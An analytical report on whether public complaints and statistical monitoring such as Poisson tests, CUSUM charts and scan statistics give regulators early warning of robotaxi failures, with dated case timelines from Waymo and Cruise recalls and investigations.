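Tickets per mile more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 and then rose by roughly another fifth. Tickets per car rose similarly, from about two a year to five and then, at the 2026 pace, to six. The per-car figures are based on Waymo's fleet size, which was over 300 cars in the city around the end of 2024, over 800 in the Bay Area in August 2025 and over 1,200 a year later.

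The tickets come only from San Francisco, but the mileage covers the whole Bay Area. If a growing share of Waymo's driving took place outside the city, tickets per mile driven in the city rose even more steeply.

Miles may also be the wrong measure of exposure for parking. Waymo's cars got 138 street-cleaning tickets in 2024, which a car can get only while parked, and Waymo doesn't publish how long its cars spend at the curb. *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) also lists 124 tickets for obstructing traffic, which are closer to the stoppages that residents report. Enforcement has changed too. KQED's *After Years of Parking Violations, SF is Stepping Up Enforcement* reports that city officials expected license plate readers on buses to produce more tickets for violations in transit lanes. The city could test whether enforcement explains a rise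 in Waymo's tickets by checking whether delivery vans' tickets rose at the same time. If they did not, Waymo's cars had probably started parking worse or waiting in worse places.

### A false alarm from bad mileage

A poor estimate of exposure can create a false warning. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated Waymo's miles in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026 by dividing an estimated total according to each area's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. This method tends to understate recent miles in areas like Austin, where Waymo had started late and was growing fast. The paper assigned Austin 7.3 million miles, so the area's 74 crashes gave a rate of about ten per million miles, the highest of the four.

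Waymo's published totals for Austin rose from 3.2 million miles in June 2025 to 21.1 million in June 2026, so its cars probably drove around 14 million miles there during the study's period. At that mileage, Austin's crash rate is about five per million miles, half the paper's figure and slightly below San Francisco's rate. The paper presents its mileage as an estimate, but a city official who saw only the rates might have opened an investigation.

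Mileage data can also arrive too late. San Francisco's incidents jumped in March 2023, in a reporting quarter that ended on May 31. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets July 1 as the deadline for that quarter's data, so a city that waited for the mileage would have lost three months.

### One count against a baseline

Suppose a city has a reasonable estimate of exposure. It can then ask how often chance alone would produce a count as high as the latest one. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of μ, the chance of seeing *k* or more is

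> P(X ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^*i* ÷ *i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1

where μ is the usual reports per mile multiplied by the miles driven in the new period.

Cruise averaged 12.3 reported incidents a month from June to November 2022 and had 27 in December. If the expected monthly count (μ) is 12.3, the chance of 27 or more is about 1 in 5,000. But if Cruise drove 50% farther in December than in an average baseline month, μ is 18.5 and the chance is about 1 in 27, so a count that high would occur by chance every couple of years.

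The count for March 2023 is harder to dismiss. The average for the previous three months, raised by 40% to account for extra miles, gives an expected count of about 30, but Cruise had 59. Under the formula, the probability of a count that high is below 1 in 100,000.

Those odds are too extreme because the incidents were not independent. One storm or outage can stop several cars, so incidents come in batches. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but in Cruise's counts from June 2022 to February 2023 it was 2.7 times the mean, partly because the number of miles driven was also changing. With that much variation, a count of 59 is about three standard deviations above the expected count, and the chance of one at least that high is a few in a thousand, so March would still merit an investigation.

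Chance has a large effect on small counts. By the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, five reports in a month are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a month. A rise from two reports to five in one district is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

### Adding up small excesses

A fault that doubles a low rate may never produce one alarming week. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) catches it by carrying each week's excess forward:

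> *S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + reports this week − *k*)

The city sets the allowance *k* between the normal rate and the rate it wants to detect, and investigates when the sum *S* reaches a limit *h*. In quiet weeks, *S* falls back toward zero. If one report a week is normal and the city wants to detect a rise to two, it might set *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
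|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *S* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no week had more than three reports, a number that chance produces in 8% of normal weeks.

With these settings, if reports follow a Poisson distribution, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 120 weeks and detects a doubling in the report rate after seven or eight weeks on average. A simpler rule, to investigate any week with four or more reports, would detect the doubling about as fast but give a false alarm every 53 weeks. Raising the threshold to five would cut false alarms to one every five years, but the city would take 19 weeks on average to detect the doubling.

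When the fleet grows, the city has to raise *k* in proportion to the miles driven. Otherwise the chart will eventually signal just because there are more cars. It will also eventually signal if residents gradually become more willing to call.

### Clusters in place and time

Sometimes complaints rise in only a few blocks, such as the streets around a new construction site, and the increase is too small to notice in the citywide total. A space-time scan statistic searches for such clusters without the analyst having to specify where or when to look. It draws circles of many sizes around many points on the map, combines each circle with time windows of different lengths, and compares the number of reports in each combination with the number expected.

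One version of the method needs no mileage. Suppose the city received 60 reports over several weeks, eight of them from one neighborhood and 15 of them in the latest week. If place and time were unrelated, the neighborhood should have had 8 × 15 ÷ 60 = 2 reports in the latest week. It had seven. The score for the cluster is a log-likelihood ratio, in which *c* is the observed count, μ the expected count and *C* the total:

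> *c* ln(*c* ÷ μ) + (*C* − *c*) ln[(*C* − *c*) ÷ (*C* − μ)] = 7 ln(7 ÷ 2) + 53 ln(53 ÷ 58) ≈ 4.0

A search through thousands of circles will always find some apparent cluster, so a score of 4.0 means nothing by itself. To judge it, the program shuffles the dates among the 60 reports, repeats the whole search and records the highest score. It does this perhaps 999 times. If 30 of the shuffled logs contain a score of at least 4.0, the p-value is 31 ÷ 1,000, or 3.1%.

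Because the expected count comes from the reports themselves, a neighborhood where complaints are always high doesn't trigger an alarm, and neither does a week when complaints rise everywhere. The method would therefore miss a software update that made every car in the city worse at once. It would also flag a neighborhood where an operator had just begun service. Waymo's downloadable data could help identify those neighborhoods. It divides the company's cumulative miles into small map cells, so subtracting one release from the next would show where driving had increased.

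### Comparing shares instead of rates

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the share for all other drugs. For robotaxis, it would compare the share of one operator's complaints that mention a given problem with the share for all other operators.

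| | Enters coned-off lanes | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 12 | 28 |
| Other operators | 10 | 90 |

> ratio = (12 ÷ 40) ÷ (10 ÷ 100) = 3

Coned-off lanes account for three times as large a share of operator A's complaints. If A doubled its fleet and complaints of every type doubled, the ratio would stay at 3.

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis tested the ratio on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain. They counted a signal when there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from equal shares, and it is 8.6 for operator A. Of the 481 signals this rule produced, 70% were side effects that doctors already recognized, 13% probably came from the patients'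 illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

Most of the side effects the ratio flagged were real, but the test doesn't show how many it missed, or whether it would have found the known ones before doctors did. Drug regulators can compare each drug with hundreds of others. San Francisco has had few complaints about any operator but Waymo since Cruise closed, so it would have to compare complaints about Waymo with earlier ones or with those in other cities.

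One type of incident can make up a high share of the total without happening at a high rate. Among the types of injury crash that Waymo lists, rear-end crashes make up 53% of its own total and 17% of the total it estimates for human drivers over the same distance. The ratio is about 3, which is high enough to count as a signal under the drug-safety rule. Yet Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the human estimate. Their share is high because other types, such as crashes at intersections, were much further below the human estimate.

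Unrelated complaints can also hide a real signal. If neighbors of operator A's depot file 40 new complaints about noise, complaints about coned-off lanes drop from 30% of A's total to 15%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. That is too low to count as a signal, even though A's cars still drive into the cones.

Differences in how companies handle and describe incidents can also produce false signals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. When a crash counted as serious if any vehicle needed a tow, backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no serious backing crashes remained. Fleets tow cars that can't drive on by themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang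 also found that Waymo and Cruise used different codes for a car with no one at the wheel, so a search for Waymo's code found 455 Waymo incidents and only one from all other companies.

### Waiting for the third report

All these methods need several reports, and those take time to arrive. If a failure happens *f* times a week and the capture rate is *p*, the city receives *fp* reports a week, and the average wait for report number *n* is

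> *n* ÷ (*fp*) weeks

If a failure happens ten times a week and the capture rate is 3%, close to the low estimate from the December 2025 blackout, it produces an average of 0.3 reports a week. The third report arrives after ten weeks on average, by which time the failure has happened about 100 times. The wait varies widely and would be longer than 20 weeks in about 6% of cases.

| Failures a week | Capture rate | Average wait for first report | Average wait for third report |
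|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 17 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 10 | 1% | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 10 | 3% | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 10% | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 50 | 3% | 5 days | 2 weeks |

A rare failure that few people report can go unnoticed for most of a year. Tripling the share of these failures that people report, for instance with a better form, cuts the time to notice the problem by two-thirds. Acting on the first report instead of the third cuts it by the same amount.

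A larger fleet also shortens the wait, but it doesn't make a warning before the first crash any more likely, because the crash comes sooner too. If each failure has a chance *q* of causing a crash instead of a report, the chance that *n* reports arrive first is

> [*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)]^*n*

The chance that reports arrive before the first crash doesn't depend on the number of failures per week. If 3% of failures are reported and there is one crash per 500 failures, at least three reports precede the first crash 82% of the time. With one crash per 100 failures, that falls to 42%, though at least one report still comes first 75% of the time.

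The table also assumes that every report is correct. If residents mistake legal behavior for this failure once every ten weeks on average, mistakes alone will produce at least three reports in about 8% of ten-week periods.

### False alarms across many tests

A city that tracks ten failure modes in 20 districts runs 200 tests a week. Suppose each combination of failure mode and district normally gets 0.3 reports a week, and then a fault adds one report a week in one district. The alert threshold determines both how often the city investigates false alarms and how long it takes to notice the fault.

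| Reports in one week that trigger an investigation | False alarms a year, all 200 tests | Average wait to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 3 | 23 weeks |
| 5 | 1 every 6 years | 94 weeks |

The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% a week, each test would need a threshold of 0.005%, which here means waiting for five reports. By then the warning would probably be useless. Cumulative-sum charts give a better trade-off between false alarms and delay, and the scan statistic already accounts for its many comparisons through the shuffled logs.

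The city can also run fewer tests by monitoring most failure modes citywide and examining single districts only where operators have expanded service or updated their software. Or it could keep the threshold at three and make the first check quick. Thirty-seven false alarms a year are manageable if staff can dismiss most of them in ten minutes by reading the complaints, but not if each one starts a formal inquiry with the operator.

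### Acting on one report

On January 13, 2023, a driverless Waymo car entered a construction site in San Francisco and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. No statistical test can find a trend in a single event, but waiting for two more like it would have been hard to defend.

SFMTA argued for taking such events seriously. Waymo calls its system the most experienced driver because every car has the experience of all the others. SFMTA replied that if the cars share strengths this way, they may also share weaknesses, so one car's error could count as 200 if 200 cars would have made the same error.

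This argument is right that one robotaxi's mistake may show what the whole fleet would do in the same situation, whereas a city learns little about other drivers from one human driver's mistake. Its arithmetic goes too far, because the other 199 cars had not driven toward a trench and most might never meet one. Before asking for a fix, the city needs to know whether the behavior is repeatable, but it no longer needs to estimate a rate. The operator can often find out whether the behavior is repeatable by replaying the car's sensor data with the current software. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after one of them ran into the back of a Muni bus that March.

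The inference fails when the cause is specific to one car or one moment, such as a broken sensor, a remote assistant's mistake or a person interfering with the vehicle. In August 2023 a group of Cruise cars froze in North Beach. The company first blamed wireless interference from a music festival and then a pedestrian, according to The Frisc. If the operator can get the cause wrong at first, a city shouldn't assume a software fault from one video. It can still ask the operator for an explanation, which is a much smaller demand than stopping the fleet.

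Acting on a single report is most justified when the report gives an exact time and place, the car clearly did something wrong, the conditions are common and the possible harm is severe. The trench incident met all four criteria. A complaint that a Waymo "drove weirdly" last week meets none and is better left in the log until similar complaints arrive.

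## Whether complaints came first in known robotaxi failures

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones. The company's near miss at an open trench in January 2023 was an early warning of that defect only if a car that stops beside a trench on a city street and a car that passes a closed freeway ramp are failing in the same way. Anyone who knows about the recall will be inclined to say they are, so a fair comparison requires setting definitions before checking the dates.

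### Rules for the timelines

Under a narrow definition of a failure mode, two events count as the same failure if the same operator's cars did the same thing in the same kind of conditions, such as driving past ramp-closure signs into a freeway work zone. A broad definition would group events in any kind of construction zone. A lead time that appears only under the broad definition is weaker evidence of early warning, because an official who had the early report could not have told the company what to fix.

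For measuring lead time, a regulatory action can be an investigation, a limit on the fleet or a company's decision to recall its cars. A camera recording counts as a report from the day someone looks at it. If a source gives only the month, the lead time is a range.

Recall filings can also show when the company learned of a defect. Federal rules require a chronology of the main events behind the recall decision, including relevant reports the company received. But the company writes the chronology and has an interest in showing that its own monitoring caught the problem.

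### Stalled cars in San Francisco

In late May 2022, according to SFMTA, managers in San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. The first federal step came about 200 days later, on December 12, when NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation of about 242 Cruise cars because some had braked too hard and others had stopped and stayed put.

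NHTSA learned of all three hard-braking incidents from mandatory crash reports, and of the stalls from Cruise itself, the press, and submissions by San Francisco's transportation agencies. It did not know how many stalls there had been and left them out of its incident table. The order requiring crash reports did not cover stalls, so without the informal sources NHTSA would have had only the braking cases to investigate. The AI Incident Database's record of the stalls includes a copy of NHTSA's document, so at least part of that record was added after NHTSA had acted.

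The investigation ended in August 2024 without a remedy for stalls. NHTSA (2024) collected data from Cruise and five other operators and found that none of the stalls it reviewed had caused a crash or an injury. It concluded that the danger depended heavily on where a car stopped and whether its hazard lights made it visible. Cruise recalled its cars that month, but only for hard braking.

Complaints therefore came first for a real and repeated failure, and they helped start an investigation. Whether they warned of anything serious depends on what counts as harm. NHTSA named delays to emergency vehicles as one of the risks when it opened the case, but its closing summary mentions only crashes and injuries.

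### Robotaxis in the way of fire crews

By the end of May 2023, San Francisco firefighters had written reports on 18 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with their work. Fire department leaders told SFMTA that these were only some of the cases. In one incident on April 25, a Waymo blocked a fire truck in the Glen Park neighborhood. The city described the reports in a May 31 filing to the CPUC and asked it to limit Waymo's hours, area and fleet size. The commission's draft approval had not mentioned firefighters.

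On August 10, the CPUC approved round-the-clock paid service for Waymo and Cruise. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The next day, 79 days after the city's filing, Cruise agreed at the DMV's request to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

Under the broad definition, in which a robotaxi gets in a fire crew's way, the city had given a clear warning. Under the narrow definition, the case is weaker. The Glen Park car belonged to another company and had blocked a fire truck's path, whereas the Cruise car entered an intersection as a fire truck was coming through. The first kind of failure may occur because the software can't work out how to clear the road, and the second because it predicts the truck's path incorrectly, so a fix for the first might not prevent the second.

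One state agency did not limit the service despite eighteen written reports, while another responded to a single collision within a day by seeking a fleet cut.

### Construction zones

NHTSA (2024) opened an investigation of Waymo on May 13, 2024, sixteen months after the trench incident. The investigation began with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. NHTSA learned of the collisions with gates and chains from mandatory crash reports, and of other incidents, including cars that entered construction zones or drove in opposing lanes, from publicly available reports. When NHTSA wrote to Waymo about the case, it had nine more reports from the same two kinds of source.

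This investigation comes closest to a controlled comparison because it covered one fleet at one time, and how NHTSA heard about an incident depended largely on whether the car had hit something. The trench incident happened 486 days before the investigation, but NHTSA did not say which public reports it had used, so it is unclear whether the trench report played a part.

NHTSA closed the case in July 2025. By then it had identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited its analysis of the data and two recalls, one for a collision with a utility pole and one for barriers such as gates and chains. Both recalls dealt with things the cars had hit,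 not with construction zones. People in Atlanta later recorded Waymos turning into streets closed for construction, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

The crash file doesn't help much in dating the problem. It includes a Waymo that bumped a temporary lane sign at 1 mph in Scottsdale, Arizona, in September 2024, according to a copy of the report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A search for "construction" would find this crash, but the road was open to traffic during the work and the car had not entered a closed area.

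The freeway recall has a much shorter history. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives this account:

- On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. On April 19, five more did so.
- On April 20, a safety committee began reviewing the events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to handle closures.
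- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.
- On May 19, the committee restricted freeway driving again.
- On June 8, the company's safety board decided on a recall.

Waymo does not say how it learned of these events. The committee met the day after the second Phoenix date and the day after the Bay Area events, so Waymo seems more likely to have learned of them from its own monitoring or a call from the scene than from a complaint passed on by a city office. Under the narrow definition, there is no known complaint before the first event, so the lead time is zero. Under the broad definition, the trench report came 1,242 days before the recall decision, which is long enough for some report to match by chance.

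The narrow definition may be too strict, however. Waymo treated missed ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area as one defect. Either the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognize the construction zone. If the trench car also failed to recognize a construction zone, which nobody outside Waymo can check, the company's standard might have put it in the same group.

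### Stopped school buses

The school-bus case has the best records because two school districts had cameras on their buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's chronology, and the districts' counts provide much of the remaining information.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Atlanta's schools date their first recorded passing to this month; they have six by mid-November |
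| August 19 | Austin's school year starts; bus cameras record 19 passings by November 14 |
| August 20 | Waymo releases the software that, by its account, introduced the defect; most cars get it in mid-September |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first event it later attributes to the defect |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
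| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all cars |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to recall 3,067 cars |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo passes another stopped school bus in Austin |
| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Atlanta's first cases came before the software that Waymo blames, so either they had a different cause or Waymo's explanation is incomplete. The videos suggest more than one behavior. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, at least three of the six show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line to get around a bus. In the others, the car slows or briefly stops, then continues, which is closer to the defect in the recall. Waymo says that defect occurred when the software classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way.

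Waymo's chronology also implies an older problem. Its engineers found the defect in October while studying "increased rates" of passings, so the company must already have had a lower rate to compare them with. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but the two districts had recorded 25 passings by then. At least 13 passings therefore either had another cause or had not led to a citation that Waymo knew about.

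If the failure is defined broadly as passing a bus whose stop arm is out, the first Atlanta recording came 139 to 169 days before the federal investigation. But a recording is not a complaint, as Austin's case shows. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any of the passings. The district reviewed its footage only after the Atlanta case. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the recordings cover a period that began on the first day of school, so the district may have had evidence of a problem for weeks without reviewing it.

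How often employees report failures is rarely measured. Here, school bus drivers reported none of about 20, even though children were getting on and off. One likely explanation is that human drivers also pass stopped school buses all the time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the same stopped bus on January 12, and only one was a Waymo. A bus driver who sees this every day may leave it to the cameras and never notice that one company's cars account for a growing share of the violations.

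NHTSA (2025) lists media reports as the reason for its investigation, and the agency's later letter to Waymo refers to a single report of a single incident. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* places that incident in Atlanta in September, so the lead time was at most 46 days. Waymo had already found its first case through its own monitoring on September 22, so the company may have known before the public did. The OECD monitor's article on the investigation is dated October 20, three days after NHTSA opened it.

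It is also unclear whether the complaints changed anything inside Waymo. Its engineers identified the defect sometime in October, and the federal investigation began in the middle of that month. NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident and through which channel it had received any complaints. It also asked for separate totals of consumer complaints, field reports, and citations or letters from schools and police, going back three years. Waymo's answers would show the order of events for every case, which no outside timeline can do.

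Outside records were more useful after the repair. On November 20, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo that five of the company's 19 violations had happened after its November 5 letter about the fix. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours, but Waymo declined.

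The last recording among the five cases was from November 14, and the rollout finished on November 17. Those cars might still have been running the old software, so the cases did not prove that the fix had failed. Later cases are stronger evidence. Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 cases in Austin and nine in Atlanta by January. In the January 12 case, the car stopped correctly and passed the bus only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A software fix could work as designed and still not prevent this kind of failure.

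The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened a case 11 days later. NHTSA's inquiry into the recall began 301 days after the January incident and covers 2,895 cars. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The districts' cameras gave people outside the company a way to check whether the defect was gone, although they did not provide the first notice of it.

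### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed, and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). That same day, Waymo restricted service in places at risk of flooding, and four days later it decided on a recall.

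The company's chronology starts with that event and mentions no complaints. People may still have complained, but there are reasons to expect few complaints. Deep water on a fast road is rare, and a car that slows down and gets through a shallow puddle appears to be driving well. The recall's production dates start in March 2022, so every car could have had the weakness since then without giving bystanders a reason to complain.

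Residents could still help show whether the repair is adequate. NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had only restricted where and when its cars drove and was still developing a final remedy. Waymo later suspended service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods there, and it did the same in San Francisco that November.

### The unanswered hotline

On June 8, 2025, while San Francisco's emergency operations center was active, 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times between 3 and 7 p.m. According to SFMTA, they spent 38 minutes on these calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The problem recurred on a larger scale 195 days later, during the December blackout. Dispatchers spent most of their call time on hold, and the mayor again contacted Waymo directly.

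This case comes closest to how an early warning should work. Public employees had experienced the same failure, with the same operator and in the same kind of emergency, more than six months before it did more damage. Waymo knew about the June failure because the mayor had contacted the company, so nobody had to find a pattern in a large log.

Despite the June warning, whatever Waymo changed before December was not enough to prevent a repeat when a blackout affected hundreds of its cars. On January 6, 2026, 212 days after the June calls, a CPUC judge formally asked how the blackout's stoppages had affected first responders. The city described the June failure in a footnote to its February reply.

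### Honking in a parking lot

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began keeping idle cars in a lot surrounded by apartment towers in San Francisco's South of Market district. The cars honked at one another as they maneuvered, sometimes at four in the morning. Neighbors complained, and one of them livestreamed the lot. Waymo explained in August that it had recently programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. It had not expected the honking to happen so often in its own lots, and it changed the software.

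Complaints clearly came first, but there is no crash report or recall to measure them against. The only end point is the company's repair, which took weeks.

The operator had complete data in this case but still needed neighbors who were trying to sleep to tell it that the honking was a problem. The honking worked as designed, since the cars were detecting one another and avoiding contact. A monitoring system that looked for collisions or stalled cars would therefore not have flagged it.

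### Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian

Complaints gave no warning of the most serious robotaxi failure in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Four reports prompted the investigation that NHTSA opened two weeks after the October 2 crash (NHTSA, 2025). Two were mandatory reports of crashes involving pedestrians, including the October 2 crash, and two were public reports of Cruise cars moving toward people in crosswalks. In hindsight, the crosswalk reports look like warnings because they also involve Cruise and pedestrians, and they would count as warnings under a broad definition such as "does not take enough care around pedestrians."

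They concerned a different failure, though. On November 7, Cruise recalled 950 cars because its software could make a car pull out of traffic after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was. A person standing in a crosswalk could not have seen that defect, because it appeared only after a crash. This crash was also unusual, with the victim lying low in front of the car. Changing how Cruise's cars approached crosswalks would not have fixed the defect.

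Cruise's own files did not single out the problem either. The company gave NHTSA 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after a crash. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five were collisions, and in each of those the car had tried to avoid the person. Anyone who ranked the reports by how often each problem occurred would have studied near misses rather than the rare decision to move after an impact.

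Residents and firefighters complained most often about Cruise cars stopping in the road, and they wanted the cars moved. On October 2, a Cruise car injured someone while trying to pull over. No one has shown that complaints about stalls caused this defect, but a company that responded to them by making its cars quicker to pull over could have made it worse.

Regulators learned of other failures through official channels first. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) the same day and filed the mandatory report five days later. No city complaint process could have been faster, and there is no sign of an earlier complaint about similar behavior. NHTSA also learned of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains through crash reports, before the May 2025 recall. A car that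 hits a chain at night may have no witness, but the company has to report the contact.

### The lead times

In the lead-time columns, "none" means that no earlier report of the failure is known, which is weaker than saying that nobody made one.

| Failure | First outside report | First formal step | Lead time, narrow definition | Lead time, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise cars stall in traffic | Late May 2022: 911 calls | December 12, 2022: NHTSA investigation | About 200 days | The same |
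| Robotaxis get in the way of fire crews | May 31, 2023, at the latest: fire department reports | August 18, 2023: cut to Cruise's fleet | None | At least 79 days |
| Waymos enter construction zones | January 13, 2023: open trench | May 13, 2024: NHTSA investigation | None for the freeway defect | 486 days |
| Waymos pass stopped school buses | May 2025: Atlanta recordings | October 17, 2025: NHTSA investigation | 46 days or less, if the reported Atlanta case had the recalled defect | 139–169 days, if someone watched the recordings at once |
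| Waymo drives into a flood | None known | April 24, 2026: recall decision | None | None |
| Waymo's hotline fails | June 8, 2025: dispatchers' calls | January 6, 2026: CPUC questions | 212 days | The same |
| Waymos honk all night | Summer 2024: neighbors | None | No end point | No end point |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | None of the same kind | October 2023: mandatory crash report | None | Unknown; the two crosswalk reports have no published dates |

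Under the narrow definition, complaints clearly came first for the stalls, the hotline and the honking, none of which led to a recall. The broad definition adds the fire crews, the construction zones and probably the school buses, but in those cases the early reports did not identify the defect that the company later fixed or the collision that led to Cruise's fleet being halved.

Part of this pattern follows from the crash file's entry rules, which exclude stalls, unanswered calls and honking. Failures involving construction zones, school buses and floods are a stronger test, because a car could have hit something in any of them, so both complaints and the crash file could have recorded them. Of the three recalls for these defects, Waymo describes how the defect was first detected only in the school-bus case, where its own monitoring found it. The other two chronologies begin with the events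 themselves and mention no complaint.

### The cases that led nowhere

All but one of these failures are well known because they ended in a crash, an investigation, a recall or a crisis. Their timelines show how often complaints preceded trouble, but a city that receives a new complaint can't use them to estimate how likely trouble is to follow.

Suppose a city has observed 50 failure modes over several years. Five ended in a recall, and complaints came first in three of those five. If residents had also complained about 27 of the other 45, then 3 of the 30 failure modes with complaints would have led to a recall. That is 10%, the same as the rate for all 50, so complaints would not help identify which failures were dangerous. If residents had complained about only nine of the other 45, the figure would be 3 of 12, or 25%, and complaints would be well worth following. A researcher who examined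 only the five recalls could not distinguish these cases, because complaints came first in three of the five in both.

There is some evidence on the missing cases. NHTSA reviewed the Cruise stalls together with those of five other operators and found no crash or injury. In a larger case involving ordinary cars, NHTSA began investigating sudden braking in Teslas with driver assistance in February 2022, after reviewing owners' complaints. When NHTSA (2026) closed the case in June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 incidents, including 1,182 complaints made directly to the agency by owners, and no crashes or injuries. This shows that a complaint can be common and consistent for four years without a crash following, though the result may not carry over to robotaxis because a Tesla has a driver who can respond when the car brakes for no reason.

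San Francisco also left behind a small forward-looking test. In its filing of May 31, 2023, SFMTA listed five kinds of incident that had emerged since January, before anyone knew which would matter:

| New kind of incident in May 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Entering marked construction zones | Federal investigation in 2024; recall for the freeway version in 2026 |
| Entering crime scenes and areas taped off around hazards such as downed power lines | No recall |
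| Crashes between other vehicles that a robotaxi had affected | No recall for this as such, though Cruise's hard-braking recall concerned crashes with vehicles behind it |
| Blocking traffic after misunderstanding a traffic officer | No recall |
| Stalling beside parked cars so that they can't leave | NHTSA's existing investigation of stalls closed without a recall for them |

One of the five has a reasonably close match in a recall three years later, but the match depends on the broad definition. Waymo and Cruise have issued at least eight recalls since that filing, covering behavior after a collision, hard braking, towed vehicles, poles, gates and chains, school buses, floods and freeway construction zones. Only the last clearly resembles anything on the city's list.

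This test is rough because the list contained only new problems, which left out stalls and blocked fire trucks in general, and because a recall is a narrow measure of harm. A city could do better by freezing its complaint log on a chosen date and having staff who don't know about later events sort the complaints into failure modes. It would then track each mode for a fixed period, including those that nobody mentions again. Austin's log goes back to 2023, which is already long enough for a first attempt.

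A study that starts from investigations and recalls can also miss cases where a complaint worked. If an operator reads a complaint, fixes the fault and nobody gets hurt, there may be no investigation or recall to find. The honking is on record mainly because it was funny enough to make the news. Less amusing faults may also have ended with a complaint and an unpublicized software update.

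## Whether minor failures predict serious harm

Complaints about stalled robotaxis can warn of crashes only if stalls and crashes share causes. If the same software fault makes a car stop in a bus lane and later hit a pedestrian, fixing it prevents both. If separate faults are responsible, the complaints would not reveal the danger to pedestrians, and the operator could eliminate every stall, which would help bus passengers, without reducing injuries.

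### The accident triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt no one. Safety managers draw the numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many still use it to decide what to fix.

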